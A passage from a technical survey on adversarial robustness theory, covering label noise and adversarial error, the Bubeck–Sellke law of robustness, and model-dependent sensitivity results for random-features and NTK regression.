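*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) makes this limit explicit for classification. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ cover all possible inputs, and that each training label is wrong with a fixed probability. Once $n$ exceeds roughly $N \log N$ divided by that probability, every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial error of at least 1/4. The proof shows that enough of the balls contain a mislabeled training point, which an attacker starting anywhere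 in the same ball can always reach.

The number of balls needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with dimension. For MNIST images and a perturbation budget of 0.2 per pixel, covering the whole cube of possible images takes more than $10^{500}$ balls, yet label noise hurts robustness in experiments with only 50,000 training images. Real images fill only a small part of that cube, but Paleka and Sanyal calculate that a lower intrinsic dimension cannot plausibly explain the whole effect. They attribute the rest to the kinds of functions that networks tend to learn.

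They also prove that no general theorem can do much better. On a high-dimensional sphere, random training points are so far apart that a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy labels and still have an adversarial error close to zero, for Euclidean budgets below 1/4. It only has to give the wrong answer in a small region around each mislabeled point, and an attacker starting from a new input will rarely be able to reach one. (Nearly all inputs in their example belong to one class, which keeps the true boundary out of reach too.)

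### The law of robustness

If a robust interpolator can exist in high dimensions, how large does a model have to be to represent it? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$, the largest change in the output per unit of Euclidean distance moved by the input. For a linear predictor this is simply $\|\hat w\|_2$. With inputs of length about 1 and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that any function whose average squared training error is at least $\eta$ below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

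$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. It assumes isoperimetry, meaning that on random inputs a function with a small Lipschitz constant almost always returns values close to its average. Gaussian inputs and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere have this property. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches random labels of −1 and 1 with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size contains only about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit the labels.

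For linear regression, $p = d$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt n$. This agrees with the earlier calculation for minimum-norm interpolation with inputs of constant length, where $\|\hat w\|_2^2$ approached $n(\|w^*\|_2^2 + \sigma^2)$ as dimensions were added.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks still need some limit, since Bubeck and Sellke construct ones with huge weights that break the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary input distributions on a bounded set. More, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Order Matter* that the Lipschitz constant in this setting must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. For a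 million examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 1,000 in two dimensions but only about 2 in twenty, which fits the pattern in Peng and Yang's results.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee good predictions on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke give an example of a smooth interpolator that puts a bump of the right height around each training point, using about $nd$ parameters. In high dimensions, new inputs lie far from every bump, so the function returns zero on nearly all of them. More and colleagues note that a smooth function that fits noisy labels has a small error on slightly perturbed training inputs, but an error of at least $\sigma^2$ against new noisy labels.

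### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The law implies that models below a certain size cannot fit noisy labels smoothly, but not that training a larger model finds a smooth fit. It is therefore consistent with Hao and Zhang's results, although it seems to favor very large models and they present their results as disproving the conjecture that overparameterization helps robustness. In their network example, the width is $e^n$, so the law's lower bound is practically zero, but gradient descent still reaches an interpolator whose adversarial risk diverges.

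Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, show that robustness depends heavily on the model. They measure sensitivity at a test input by multiplying the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input by the length of the input. For a robust model, this product stays bounded as the problem grows.

For random-features regression, which trains only the output weights of a two-layer network, minimum-norm interpolation of noisy labels has a sensitivity of at least order $n^{1/6}$, however many features are used. This result assumes that $n$ is well below $d^{3/2}$ and that the activation function has a nonzero average slope.

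The NTK model can be much less sensitive. If the activation function is even (it gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$), sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the law. The proof covers networks with at most about $d$ hidden units, so it establishes robustness only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

In simulations with 1,000 input dimensions, sensitivity kept falling as Bombari and colleagues added parameters to models with the even activation $z^2$. With tanh, which is not an even function, it leveled off at a much higher value. Experiments on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference.

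This robustness may greatly reduce accuracy. An NTK model with an even activation returns the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so it cannot represent a linear relation such as $x^\top w^*$, and the theorem does not cover its error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke suggest a simpler way to avoid the law, by stopping training once the training error reaches the noise level. The law applies only to models that fit the training labels more closely than that.
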